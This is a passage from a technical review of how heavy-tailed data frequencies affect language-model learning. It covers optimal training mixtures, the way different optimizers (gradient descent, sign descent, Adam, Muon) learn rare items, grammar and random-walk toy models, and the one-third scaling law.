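Fully trained models from other families show a similar bias. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on ten attributes, such as river length and stadium capacity. To separate the clues, they used sets of questions in which the more popular entity was correct exactly half the time. Models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the right entity was the more popular one. The order of the entities in the question had a larger effect, and nearly doubled one small model's chance of a correct answer.

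Lehmann and colleagues also asked the models directly for each entity's value. Ranking the entities by these numbers gave more correct answers than asking the models to compare the entities. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their numbers more when the numbers were accurate, while those with 7 or 8 billion did not. Asking a model to reason in writing before answering made it use its numbers more consistently. The smaller OLMo-2 models among the ten tested may therefore have known the facts but lacked a way to use them.

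### The best mixture for independent skills

Chan, Huang and colleagues suggest that flattening heavy-tailed frequencies in training data could make learning more efficient. A simple model shows how much flattening to expect even with no shortcut to remove.

Suppose that skill k makes up a fraction p_k of the test and a fraction q_k of N training examples. The skills are independent and equally hard, and the error on each falls as a power b of the number of examples of it. The test error is then

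$$L(q) = \sum_k p_k\, A\,(q_k N)^{-b}$$

At the best mixture, moving a few examples from one skill to another makes no difference to the total error. The benefit of a little more data must therefore be the same for every skill:

$$b\,A\,N^{-b}\,p_k\,q_k^{-(b+1)} = \lambda$$

where λ is the same number for all k. Solving for q_k, and making the shares add up to one, gives

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{\,1/(1+b)}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,1/(1+b)}}$$

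The power 1/(1 + b) is less than one, so the training mixture should be flatter than the test distribution. If the test distribution is Zipfian with exponent s, the training data should have exponent s/(1 + b), and if it is uniform, the training data should be uniform too.

In *Shift is Good*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. With b = 1, error is lowest when a student divides study time in the ratio √0.9 to √0.1, or 75% to 25%. With 100 hours of study, the error under this model is 0.9/75 + 0.1/25, or 1.6%. Splitting the hours 90 to 10 to match the exam would give 0.9/90 + 0.1/10, or 2%.

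The best amount of flattening depends heavily on b. The table applies the formula to 1,000 skills and a test with s = 1. Errors are relative to the error from training on the same frequencies as the test.

| Learning exponent b | Best training exponent | Error with the best mixture | Error with uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.40 |
| 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

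When b = 1, uniform training is no better than matched training, and the best mixture lies halfway between them. When b = 0.28, the data exponent from the original Chinchilla study, the best mixture cuts the error by 4% compared with matched training, while uniform data raises it by 36%. To reach the same error as matched training, the best mixture needs about 12% fewer examples, and uniform data needs about three times as many. The Chinchilla exponent describes average loss rather than a single skill, so these results are only a rough guide. They suggest that flattening the training data slightly works best when the test is as skewed as natural text.

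Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues prove a more general version in which skills can have different learning exponents. As the amount of data N grows, the skills with the smallest exponent should take up nearly all of it, because the model improves on the others quickly with few examples. If one skill has an exponent of 0.5 and another has an exponent of 1, the best share for the second falls as N^(−1/4), so it shrinks to a tenth of its size when the data grows 10,000-fold.

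In that model, a better mixture lowers the error by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent of N. For memorisation, it can change the exponent too. If one example is enough to learn an item, as in Hutter's theory, and there are at least as many items as examples, matched training gives an error of about N^(−(s−1)/s), while the best mixture gives about N^(−(s−1)). For s = 1.5, these are N^(−1/3) and N^(−1/2).

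The gain comes from using fewer examples of items the model has already seen. In the best mixture, an item's share falls only with the logarithm of its rank and reaches zero near rank N/s. The head is much flatter than in the test distribution, but most of the tail is missing.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues also prove that, with three or more independent components, for nearly every test mixture some different training mixture works better than a matching one, unless extra data has no effect. The result holds for any learning algorithm, but it doesn't give the direction of the best shift or guarantee a large gain.

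They tested the idea on a small transformer that had to apply a chain of 10 to 50 functions to a digit and write out each intermediate result. There were 100,000 functions, and the test examples sampled them from a Zipf distribution with s = 1.5. In one run, the training data had the same distribution as the test. In the other, 30% of the training data consisted of single-function examples with all functions equally common. On chains of ten, the model reached 6.5% error after 1.7 billion tokens of the mixed data, compared with 4.1 billion tokens of the matched data. The reduction was similar on longer chains.

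This agrees with the theory, but the added examples were also shorter. A control run with single-function examples drawn from the skewed distribution would show how much of the gain came from flattening the distribution. The written steps make the task close to learning each function separately, which may be why adding uniform data helped here but skew helped in the permutation task, where the model had to give the final answer directly.

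### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula also gives uniform training as the best choice for the country comparisons, because their test weights all pairs equally. This agreement is not strong support for the formula, which leaves out the frequency shortcut and would give the same answer for any such test.

Unequal difficulty changes the recommended training mixture even when skills are independent. If skill k has its own error scale A_k, its best share of the training data is proportional to (A_k p_k)^(1/(1+b)). When common skills are much harder than rare ones, as with the opening positions in AlphaZero's games, the best training mixture can be *more* skewed than the test distribution.

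The derivation also assumes that each further example of a skill helps less than the last. This is false on a plateau, where it can be better to leave some items out, as it was in the biography experiments with a threshold.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues consider a case in which every example, whatever its skill, reduces a shared part of the error. This transfer between skills does not change the best share of data for each skill, because the shared part depends only on the total amount of data. But in the multi-step experiments, examples of common skills helped with rare skills more than other examples did. This kind of transfer can favour skewed training data, even when the test weights all skills equally.

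Limited capacity makes skills compete instead. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extend the quantization model to several sources of text that share common skills but have different rare ones. Giving more weight to code, for instance, makes rare coding skills more valuable during training, so they take up capacity that the model might have used for rare facts. The loss on one source therefore depends on the weights of all the others. If capacity were the only limit, the best training mixture would match the test mixture, because the best use of capacity in training would then also be the best use in the test. But Dai and Zheng find that limited data shifts the best weights towards sources that are harder to learn.

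*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also includes model size in its formula, and reports predicting loss more accurately than methods that treat size and mixture separately. The best mixture for a small model may therefore not be the best for a large one.

The formula gives only the number of examples a learner needs, but sometimes the hard part is finding the solution. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* that the main benefit of changing the training data is often computational. Their leading example is parity with some wrong labels, written with bits of +1 and −1. As in the sign task, uniform examples contain enough information, but no known method can extract it efficiently.

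They replace half of the uniform examples with strings in which each of the d bits is +1 with probability 1 − 1/d. On average, one bit in such a string is −1. When exactly one bit is −1, the correct answer is −1 if that bit matters and +1 if it doesn't, so the example tests that bit alone. With this mixture, a simple algorithm learns any parity rule from roughly d² log d examples, even with some wrong labels, and then does well on any test distribution. Under the formula for independent skills, uniform training data would have been best for a uniform test.

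According to *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026), regression samples that put more weight on "high-frequency directions" can be more useful than the same number of samples from the test distribution, and can make the error fall as a faster power of the amount of data. "High-frequency" normally refers to fine detail in the function, not to common items. The data usually vary least along these directions, so giving them more weight is probably closer to flattening than to adding skew.

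These interactions make it hard to choose a mixture for real text by formula. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Chen and colleagues in which none of the mixing methods tested consistently beat uniform sampling of the sources. The 2026 paper attributes this to formulas that leave out interactions between sources. Uniform sampling in that comparison gives equal shares to sources such as books and web pages, but the words and facts within each source can remain as skewed as before.

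## How the optimizer changes the delay for rare items

The mixture formulas relate error to the number of examples but leave out the optimizer, the algorithm that uses those examples to update a model's parameters. On the same skewed data, one optimizer may need thousands more steps to learn a rare item than a common one, while another needs about the same number for both.

Four optimizers come up in this research:

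- Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient (the slope of the loss). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples.
- Sign descent changes every parameter by the same fixed amount and takes only the direction from the gradient.
- Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Without the averaging it becomes sign descent, which theorists often study in its place because it is simpler.
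- Muon treats a whole weight matrix at once. It splits the gradient matrix into perpendicular directions and gives them all the same strength.

### Why gradient descent is slow on rare words

The simplest model of text is a bigram model, which predicts the next word from the current word alone. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed one that keeps its predictions in a table W, where W_ij is the predicted probability that word j follows word i. Suppose that word i makes up a fraction p_i of the text and that word j really follows it with probability p_{j|i}. Up to a constant, the average squared error is

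$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \sum_j \left(W_{ij} - p_{j\mid i}\right)^2$$

The gradient for one entry is p_i(W_ij − p_{j|i}), or the word's frequency times the entry's current error, e_ij. Each step of gradient descent subtracts η times this gradient, where η is the learning rate, so

$$e_{ij}(t+1) = (1-\eta\,p_i)\,e_{ij}(t), \qquad e_{ij}(t) = (1-\eta\,p_i)^t\,e_{ij}(0)$$

The error therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to the word's frequency. Raising the learning rate helps only below 2/p_1, because above that the error on the most common word grows with every step. Kunstner and Bach use a learning rate of 1/p_1. With Zipfian data, each step then multiplies the error on the word of rank r by 1 − r^(−s).

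At s = 1, the model learns the word of rank 1 in a single step. The error for the word of rank 1,000 shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so half remains after 693 steps and 1% after about 4,600. Raising the learning rate to 1.9/p_1 cuts the 4,600 steps to about 2,400, but the prediction for the most common word then overshoots at every step, and its error shrinks by only 10% per step.

Sign descent removes this difference. Suppose each of the two words is always followed by one particular word, so one entry in each row has to rise from 0 to 1. With a step of 0.01, both entries reach 1 after 100 steps.

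In the thousand-item calculation, rare items were delayed because examples of them took time to appear. Here, every step uses the whole dataset, so the rare word is always present and the delay comes entirely from the optimizer. Training on small batches can involve both delays, and changing the optimizer can shorten only the second.

### The evidence from text and images

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) first proposed that Adam's advantage on text comes from rare words. They trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens it had to predict into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the data. The loss fell in every group with Adam, but barely fell in the rarest groups with SGD.

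That is only a correlation, since rare tokens may also be harder to predict. To test whether frequency was the cause, the researchers used images, where SGD and Adam usually perform about equally well. They took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten classes of roughly 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. They made the new classes by copying existing images and adding a barcode in the corner. Half of the images were then in common classes and half in rare ones. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. On the original digits, both optimizers brought the loss to zero. The same gap appeared when the researchers gave the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a Zipfian distribution with s = 1.

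The gap between Adam and SGD remained when every step used all the data, so it doesn't depend on rare classes being absent from small batches. Sign descent behaved much like Adam, whereas rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped less, which suggests that the benefit comes from adjusting parameters individually. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved SGD.

Slow learning of rare items becomes a serious problem when the data has a long tail. If 99% of examples belong to one class and 1% to another, learning the small class slowly hardly affects the average loss. But in a Zipfian vocabulary of 50,000 words with s = 1, words beyond rank 224 make up 47% of the text.

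Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage, and they note that imbalance doesn't always slow gradient descent. If all examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, the model can fit each one separately and learns every class quickly. They also focused on training loss, although GPT-2's validation loss behaved similarly.

*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) supports part of the explanation with a bound on gradients in a language model's output layer. By this bound, a token's gradient is small if the token is rare and the model assigns it a low probability. Adam divides by the size of this gradient, which gives the token a much larger effective learning rate.

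Small batches can work against sign descent, however. According to *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026), when a token is missing from a batch, sign descent lowers its score by a full step however improbable the token already is, whereas under SGD the reduction shrinks as the probability falls. With sign descent, a token that appears in 1% of batches gets 99 steps down for every step up. Most tokens are missing from most batches, so many scores fall together, and a shift shared by all scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rule therefore doesn't by itself give the size of the underestimate, but it does show that the full-batch result, in which rarity makes no difference, need not hold in ordinary training.

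### Vocabulary size and the hard case at s = 1

Kunstner and Bach asked how the number of training steps grows with the vocabulary. They assumed that both the words and the words that follow each of them have Zipfian frequencies with the same exponent. Under gradient descent, the share of the initial avoidable error that remains after t steps is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{d} p_r\left(1-r^{-s}\right)^{2t}$$

where d is the number of words. The exponent is 2t because the loss squares the error.

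Gradient descent is slowest when the rare words are far rarer than the most common one and also account for much of the error. The table shows both conditions for a vocabulary of 50,000 and the growth in steps that the formulas predict.

| Skew exponent s | Frequency of the most common word relative to the rarest | Share of text from words beyond rank 224 | Steps needed if the vocabulary grows 100-fold |
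|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 224 times | 94% | × 10 |
| 1 | 50,000 times | 47% | × 63 |
| 2 | 2.5 billion times | 0.3% | × 1 |

At s = 0.5, nearly all the text comes from the tail, but the tail isn't learned much later than the common items. At s = 2, the tail is learned far later but contributes almost nothing to the loss, so a fixed number of steps is enough for any vocabulary size. At s = 1, the tail is learned much later and still contributes substantially to the loss, so the number of steps grows as d^(1−ε), where ε is the share of the error that may remain. The 63 in the table is for ε = 0.1. As ε approaches zero, the growth becomes almost proportional to vocabulary size.

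Sign descent has a different weakness because it moves each entry by a fixed step η. Once an entry reaches its target, it bounces around it with an error of about η/2. Larger steps reach the targets sooner but leave larger errors. Each row has d entries, so its squared errors add up to about dη²/4. To keep this total small as the vocabulary grows, the step has to shrink as 1/√d, so training time grows as √d.

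At s = 1, this is much better than the growth under gradient descent, provided that the model has to be accurate. For a vocabulary of 50,000, their equations give:

| Share of avoidable error remaining | Steps of gradient descent | Steps of sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 47 | about 62 |
| 10% | about 5,500 | about 250 |
| 1% | about 35,000 | about 860 |

Gradient descent removes the easy half of the error as quickly as sign descent does, because that half comes from common words. A comparison early in training could therefore miss the difference between the two optimizers. The figures for sign descent are based on the best step size for each training length.

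Sign descent's advantage over gradient descent depends on the Zipf exponent s. When s is above 1, gradient descent no longer slows down as the vocabulary grows, but sign descent still does, so gradient descent is faster once the vocabulary is large enough. Adam may therefore do well on text partly because word frequencies have an exponent near 1.

Kunstner and Bach checked the predictions on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with vocabularies of up to 32,000 tokens. With one constant fitted to each curve, the number of steps grew with vocabulary size roughly as predicted for both methods. But the model is very simple. It has no hidden layers and is trained with squared error on all the data at every step. Sign descent also lacks the momentum that Adam uses to dampen the bouncing.

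### When rare and common items share parameters

The bigram table favours sign descent because every word has its own row, but a neural network stores many items in the same parameters. If a common fact pushes one parameter up by 0.9 and a rare fact pushes it down by 0.1, the total is 0.8 upwards. Sign descent then takes a full step up, which is the wrong direction for the rare fact.

Muon equalises directions in the weight matrix instead of individual parameters. To see why this helps, suppose that a matrix W stores facts as pairs of vectors, so that multiplying W by the vector v_i for a question should give the vector u_i for its answer. Researchers call this a linear associative memory. At the start of training, the updates from gradient descent and Muon are approximately proportional to

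$$\text{gradient descent:}\;\sum_i p_i\,u_i v_i^{\top} \qquad\qquad \text{Muon:}\;\sum_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

if the question vectors are all perpendicular to one another, and the answer vectors are too. Each fact then has its own direction, whose strength in the gradient is the fact's frequency. Muon sets all the strengths to the same value, and the frequencies drop out.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, proved a version of this for data with one group of common facts and one of rare facts. By the time a model trained with Muon has learned its best-known fact, it has learned its worst-known fact almost equally well. Sign descent, their stand-in for Adam, does as well when different facts use different parameters, but when facts share parameters, the model can learn some facts much less well than others.

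They also trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies followed a power law. SGD, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most common people. On the rarest, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did considerably better than Adam. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the parts of attention that carry content kept most of the benefit, while using it only for the parts that determine where the model attends kept little. This fits the earlier biography experiments, in which the feed-forward layers appeared to store the facts.

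Real models probably store more facts than they have perpendicular directions. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, therefore used random vectors, which overlap slightly, and power-law frequencies with s above 1. They counted how many of the most common facts the matrix recalls after one training step on unlimited data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers for vectors of length d are

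$$\text{gradient descent:}\; d^{\,1/(2s)} \qquad\qquad \text{Muon:}\; d^{\,1+1/(2s)}$$

With d = 1,000 and s = 1.5, these come to about 10 and 10,000. In an approximate analysis of later steps, gradient descent catches up once it has learned about d facts, and both methods approach the most the matrix can hold. To catch up, gradient descent needs a learning rate that keeps rising, which was numerically unstable in the simulations.

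Muon also can't learn facts it hasn't seen. In a batch of B examples, facts beyond a rank of about B^(1/s) rarely appear, so with small batches both methods recall about the same number of facts after one step.

This theory doesn't cover Adam, but Kim and colleagues compared Adam with Muon and SGD in an experiment on in-context learning. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which one token, the trigger, was followed by another, the output. When the trigger came up again, the model had to predict the same output. During training, they drew either the triggers or the outputs from a power law and varied its exponent, s. They tested the models on uniform data. At s = 0, Muon and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, did about equally well. As s rose, AdamW's accuracy fell sharply while Muon's fell much less.

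The researchers chose the best learning rate separately for each setting, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. But they took these measurements after only 512 steps, and the theory predicts that Muon's advantage over gradient descent is largest early on, so AdamW might have caught up later. Even so, the optimizer may account for part of the decline in the image-and-label results, where in-context learning also weakened as skew increased.

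### Too little width or too few steps

Small model size, like slow optimization, can leave rare words poorly learned. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) study this effect in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. They start from the same bigram table but represent each word by N fixed random numbers, so a model with small N can't give every word its own independent predictions. They always use the best possible fit, so the choice of optimizer doesn't affect their results.

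Their formula for the remaining error has one term for limited width and another for limited data. The data term measures how much of the chance variation in the training counts a narrow model fails to fit. It is at most the number of distinct words divided by the number of training tokens, which is about 1.6% for all of WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and 0.002% for their much larger web corpus. The term describes error on the training data, not how well the model would predict new text.

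At s = 1, the width term looks remarkably like the result for gradient descent. In the limit of a large vocabulary, the shares of avoidable error that remain are

$$\text{width } N:\; 1-\frac{\ln N}{\ln d} \qquad\qquad t \text{ steps of gradient descent}:\; 1-\frac{\ln (2t)}{\ln d}$$

With 50,000 words, a perfectly trained model of width 500 has about 43% of the error left. The formula gives the same figure for a full-width model after 250 steps of gradient descent, so average loss alone can't distinguish the two. More training would reduce the error only in the second model, and a better optimizer would reduce it faster.

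When s is above 1, the width term falls as N^(−(s−1)), the same exponent that the quantization model predicts for model size. Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 for their two text collections, just below 1, where vocabulary size matters. Their predictions closely matched the error of models they trained to convergence on samples of this text, but they did not compare optimizers.

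### Experiments that used a single optimizer

The parity networks of Michaud and colleagues, trained with Adam, learned rare tasks sooner than expected, while the two-layer network of Nam and colleagues, trained with plain SGD, learned less of them than predicted. The choice of optimizer may explain this difference. Training the same parity network with both optimizers would be a simple test.

The optimizer can also change the shape of an overall learning curve. In the bigram model with s = 1.5, training for ten times as many steps reduces the remaining error to about 46% of its earlier value with gradient descent, the same figure as in the theories of skewed skills, and to about 1% with well-tuned sign descent, once training is long enough for the vocabulary. A scaling exponent for training time therefore can't be used to measure the data's skew unless the optimizer's effect is known.

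The best amount of skew for training may also depend on the optimizer. For both the biographies and the permutations, skew helped early and then slowed learning in the tail. Skew would do less harm with an optimizer that speeds up learning in the tail, so the best exponent might be higher.

Comparisons across exponents also require tuning the learning rate separately for each exponent. For gradient descent on the bigram model, the highest stable learning rate is 2/p_1. With 1,000 items, p_1 is 0.001 at s = 0 and about 0.13 at s = 1, which lowers that limit by a factor of more than 100. A learning rate tuned on uniform data could therefore make training on skewed data fail for reasons unrelated to how learnable the rare items are.

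So far, the direct evidence on rare items comes from small models. The GPT-2 model has about 124 million parameters and the biography model 160 million. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with 700 million parameters, but only to see which layers benefit from Muon. Other groups have used Muon to pretrain much larger language models with good results, but a lower average loss doesn't show whether the gain came from rare items.

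Muon's advantage may not last through later training either. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. For larger models, the reversal came at a lower ratio of training tokens to parameters. They compared performance after fine-tuning rather than performance on rare items, so their results don't show whether Muon's lead on rare items shrinks in the same way.

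## Grammars and toy networks whose learning curves do not follow the skew

In the theories of skewed skills, the skew exponent s also sets the slope of the learning curve. The avoidable loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −(s−1)/s, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. This relation already failed in the bigram model when sign descent replaced gradient descent. Other researchers have made it fail by changing the task, the output function or the width of the network, and some obtained power-law learning curves from data with no power law.

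### A grammar with two levels

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* uses an artificial grammar that builds each sequence from a label by repeated substitution. Every level has v symbols, and every symbol has m production rules, each of which replaces it with a group of symbols from the level below. The rules are random but stay fixed once chosen. Here is a small version with v = 3 and m = 2, in which every group is a pair:

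| Level | Rules |
|---|---|
| Labels | A → PQ or RP; B → QQ or RR; C → QP or RQ |
| Hidden symbols | P → xy or zz; Q → yx or zy; R → yz or xz |

The model's input contains only the tokens x, y and z. Label A might become PQ, then P might become xy and Q yx, giving the sequence xyyx. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from xyyx to PQ and then to A.

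To add skew, the researchers gave the rules at one level Zipfian frequencies and kept the other levels uniform. For example, if the bottom level has s = 2, P becomes xy 80% of the time and zz 20% of the time.

A network can learn that xy and zz both stand for P because they occur with the same labels in the same proportions. The theory assumes that a network learns a rule as soon as it has enough data to distinguish such correlations from chance.

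### Classification, where skew sets the slope

In the first task, the network sees the whole sequence and has to name the label. For a bottom-level rule with frequency f_k, the correlation with the label is proportional to f_k, while the sampling noise from D examples is proportional to √(f_k/D). The noise is therefore small enough once D reaches about

$$D_k \approx \frac{v\,m^{h-1}}{f_k}$$

where h is the number of levels. A rule that is ten times rarer needs ten times the data, as in the thousand-item calculation. With two levels and v = m = 25, a network learns all the rules at about 15,600 sequences if they are equally common. At s = 2, it learns the most common rules at about 1,000 sequences and the rarest at about 630,000.

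The network usually gets a label right only if it has learned every pair in the sequence. Its error therefore falls in proportion to the total frequency of the rules it hasn't learned, which gives the familiar power law in the amount of data, with exponent −(s−1)/s. The depth of the grammar determines how much data the network needs before this decline begins, but not its slope.

Hutter derived this exponent for memorisation, but the network isn't memorising sequences. A three-level grammar with v = m = 10 can produce 100 million sequences, but with uniform rules the theory predicts that about 10,000 examples are enough to learn it.

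The researchers tested these predictions on convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs layer by layer. The error curves closely matched the theory for several skew exponents and numbers of rules. Moving the skew from one level of the grammar to another made little difference.

### Next-token prediction, where depth sets the slope

In the second task, the network receives all but the last token and has to predict the last one. Suppose the sequence begins xyy. Based on the third token alone, the last token could be x or z, because yx and yz are both valid pairs. A network that also recognises xy as P can rule out z. The only pair of hidden symbols that begins with P is PQ, so the last two tokens come from Q and the answer must be x.

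Correlations with the last token weaken with distance, so a network needs more data to learn each further level of the grammar. For rule k at level ℓ, from the second level up, the amount grows as

$$D_{\ell,k} \propto \frac{m^{2\ell}}{f_k \sum_j f_j^2}$$

Each further level therefore takes m² times as much data. For a grammar of pairs, it also multiplies the avoidable loss by about m/v. With v = 32 and m = 8, a level takes 64 times the data and cuts the avoidable loss to a quarter. Since 4 is the cube root of 64, the loss falls as D^(−1/3). In general,

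$$L - L_\infty \propto D^{-\ln(v/m)/(2\ln m)}$$

(The published formula has v/m upside down, which would make the loss rise with more data, but the derivation gives this version.)

Skew changes f_k and the sum of squared frequencies, but neither depends on the level. Skew therefore multiplies the data needed at every level by the same factor, which shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. It also multiplies the loss remaining at each level by a constant factor. Classification has no such sequence of levels, because once a network can identify the bottom-level symbols, the remaining problem is an easier version of the same one, and the network soon learns the rest. Only the tail of rare rules still takes long to learn.

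The researchers trained four-layer transformers on a four-level grammar with v = 32 and m = 8. They varied the bottom-level rules from uniform to the extreme in which each symbol always uses the same rule. The curves all declined at about the predicted slope of −1/3, though the researchers compared them with a guide line rather than with fitted exponents.

Skew set the slope in a grammar with only one level. There the loss approached its limit as the power −(s−1)/s, because the network could only memorise pairs. The independence from skew therefore depends on new levels continuing to appear. It may also depend on the short tail. With eight rules per symbol and s = 2, the rarest rule takes 64 times as much data as the most common one, the same factor that separates one level from the next. Natural language has a far longer tail, so learning the rare items at one level could overlap with learning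 several later levels. Unlike real language, the grammar also has a fixed tree shape and no context-dependent rules.

### Longer context in real text

Two of the same researchers later tested the idea on text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two measurements. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards a limit as n^(−γ). With D training tokens, the sampling noise in a correlation is about 1/√D. The furthest distance at which a model can detect correlations is therefore

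$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its avoidable loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories written by language models) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 |

On TinyStories, ten times the data would let a model use context about 3.7 times as long. The predicted slopes matched those of small transformers within measurement error. In a more demanding test, the researchers split the loss by the number of preceding tokens available. The resulting curves looked very different, but they nearly coincided when the researchers rescaled the loss by n^γ and the data by n^(2β).

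This is good evidence that models learn to use longer context as the data grows. But the prediction is not fully independent of the models, because the researchers had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks. The tests also cover only a few tens of tokens of usable context. Although s does not appear in the formula, the strongest correlations probably involve common tokens, so word frequencies still affect the measurement of β.

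### Random walks with no power law

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) removed power laws from the data. They built a random graph of 8,192 points, with about 13 links per point, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step of a random walk along the links. The walk was equally likely to follow any link from a point, and it visited most points about equally often.

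The avoidable loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, D, with an average exponent of 0.75. The best exponential fits had about 24 times the squared error of the power-law fits. The power law is less surprising given that simply counting which point follows which gives an error proportional to 1/D. Graphs with a power law in the number of links gave similar results.

The same researchers also trained transformers on text generated by a bigram model. This text has roughly the same word frequencies as the web pages the bigram model learned from, but none of their longer structure. The exponent for model size was about 0.98, compared with about 0.5 on the web pages, so word skew can't be the only influence on this exponent. The exponent for data was close to 0.5 in both cases.

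A fit to a loss curve should include a constant for the loss that no model can remove, and omitting it can easily distort the slope. Michaud and colleagues omitted it when they obtained the exponent of 0.083 that implied s = 1.083 for skills. When Barkeshli and colleagues added the constant to the fit for the Pythia models, the exponent for model size nearly doubled, which would put s at about 1.16.

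### The one-third law

A language model's output function can also produce a power law. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores y_i into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. When one answer is nearly certain, its score has to rise far above the others. As the model's prediction approaches that near-certainty, the gradient shrinks and progress slows.

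Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, analysed this in a one-layer network that learns to copy the output probabilities of another network. They assume that the learner's scores soon have the right pattern and only need to grow. Let B be the size of the scores. Most of the remaining loss comes from inputs where the two leading answers are almost tied, and the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/B. The loss is then also proportional to 1/B, and its gradient to 1/B². Gradient descent therefore gives

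$$\frac{dB}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{B^2}, \qquad B \propto \tau^{1/3}, \qquad L \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

where τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates used so far. Halving the loss takes eight times as much training.

The result holds only for peaked distributions, in which a few answers have most of the probability, and only while the scores are large but still well below their targets. With flat distributions, the loss fell roughly exponentially. The optimizer must also follow the gradient closely on average, which Adam did in these experiments unless the learning rate was too high.

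Liu and colleagues then added a power law to the inputs and, in other runs, to the network being copied, but the exponent stayed near 1/3. When they removed the softmax and trained on squared error, the loss fell exponentially if the inputs had no skew, and as a power law with exponent −(s−1)/s if the inputs followed a power law with exponent s above 1. This control is convincing because it shows that the same skew can set the slope under one loss function and not under another. But the skew was in how much the inputs varied along different directions, not in how often separate items appeared.

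The researchers also fitted the loss of four Pythia models and three OLMo-2 models at different points in training. After they subtracted a fitted constant for each model, the later part of the curves had exponents close to 1/3. In the Pythia models, the scores grew at about the predicted rate at first and then stopped, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The derivation doesn't cover this later period. The researchers suggest that the pattern of scores was still improving, and they saw something similar in the toy network with weight decay.

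An exponent of 1/3 is weak evidence for any one cause, because the skewed-skill theories give that value at s = 1.5 and the four-level grammar gives it with v = 32 and m = 8.

### Features that share dimensions

Language models appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features must overlap, which is called superposition. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied its effect with a small network that receives 1,024 features and has to reproduce each feature i at a target strength of i^(−b). The features appear with Zipfian frequencies. They trained the network with stochastic gradient descent on squared error.

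If the network has a separate dimension for every feature, it learns the features in order of frequency, and its loss falls with training time as the power

$$-\frac{s+2b-1}{s}$$

With b = 0, this is again −(s−1)/s. At s = 1.1, ten times as much training reduces the loss by only about 19%.

The researchers then used a random projection to compress the 1,024 features into between 128 and 512 dimensions. In the middle of training, the loss now fell roughly as 1/t, whatever the skew or the value of b, so ten times as much training removed about 90% of the loss. The exponent was the same when the projection was also trained.

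Chen and colleagues explain that random mixing gives every parameter a signal from both common and rare features, so the losses on all the features fall together. The mixing probably helps so much because the task is nearly the same for every feature. When b = 0, the network only has to copy its input, and what it learns from a common feature also works for a rare one. Learning a fact about one person doesn't help in the same way with facts about another, so sharing parameters can slow the learning of some facts, as in the associative-memory experiments.

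The speed-up is also temporary, because a compressed network eventually reaches a loss that it can't reduce further. Chen and colleagues have not derived the exponent of 1, which appeared only when the network had a nonlinear output. That exponent is far from the values near 0.3 that researchers have measured for language models, so superposition alone doesn't account for those values.

### The slope of average loss and the timing of single abilities

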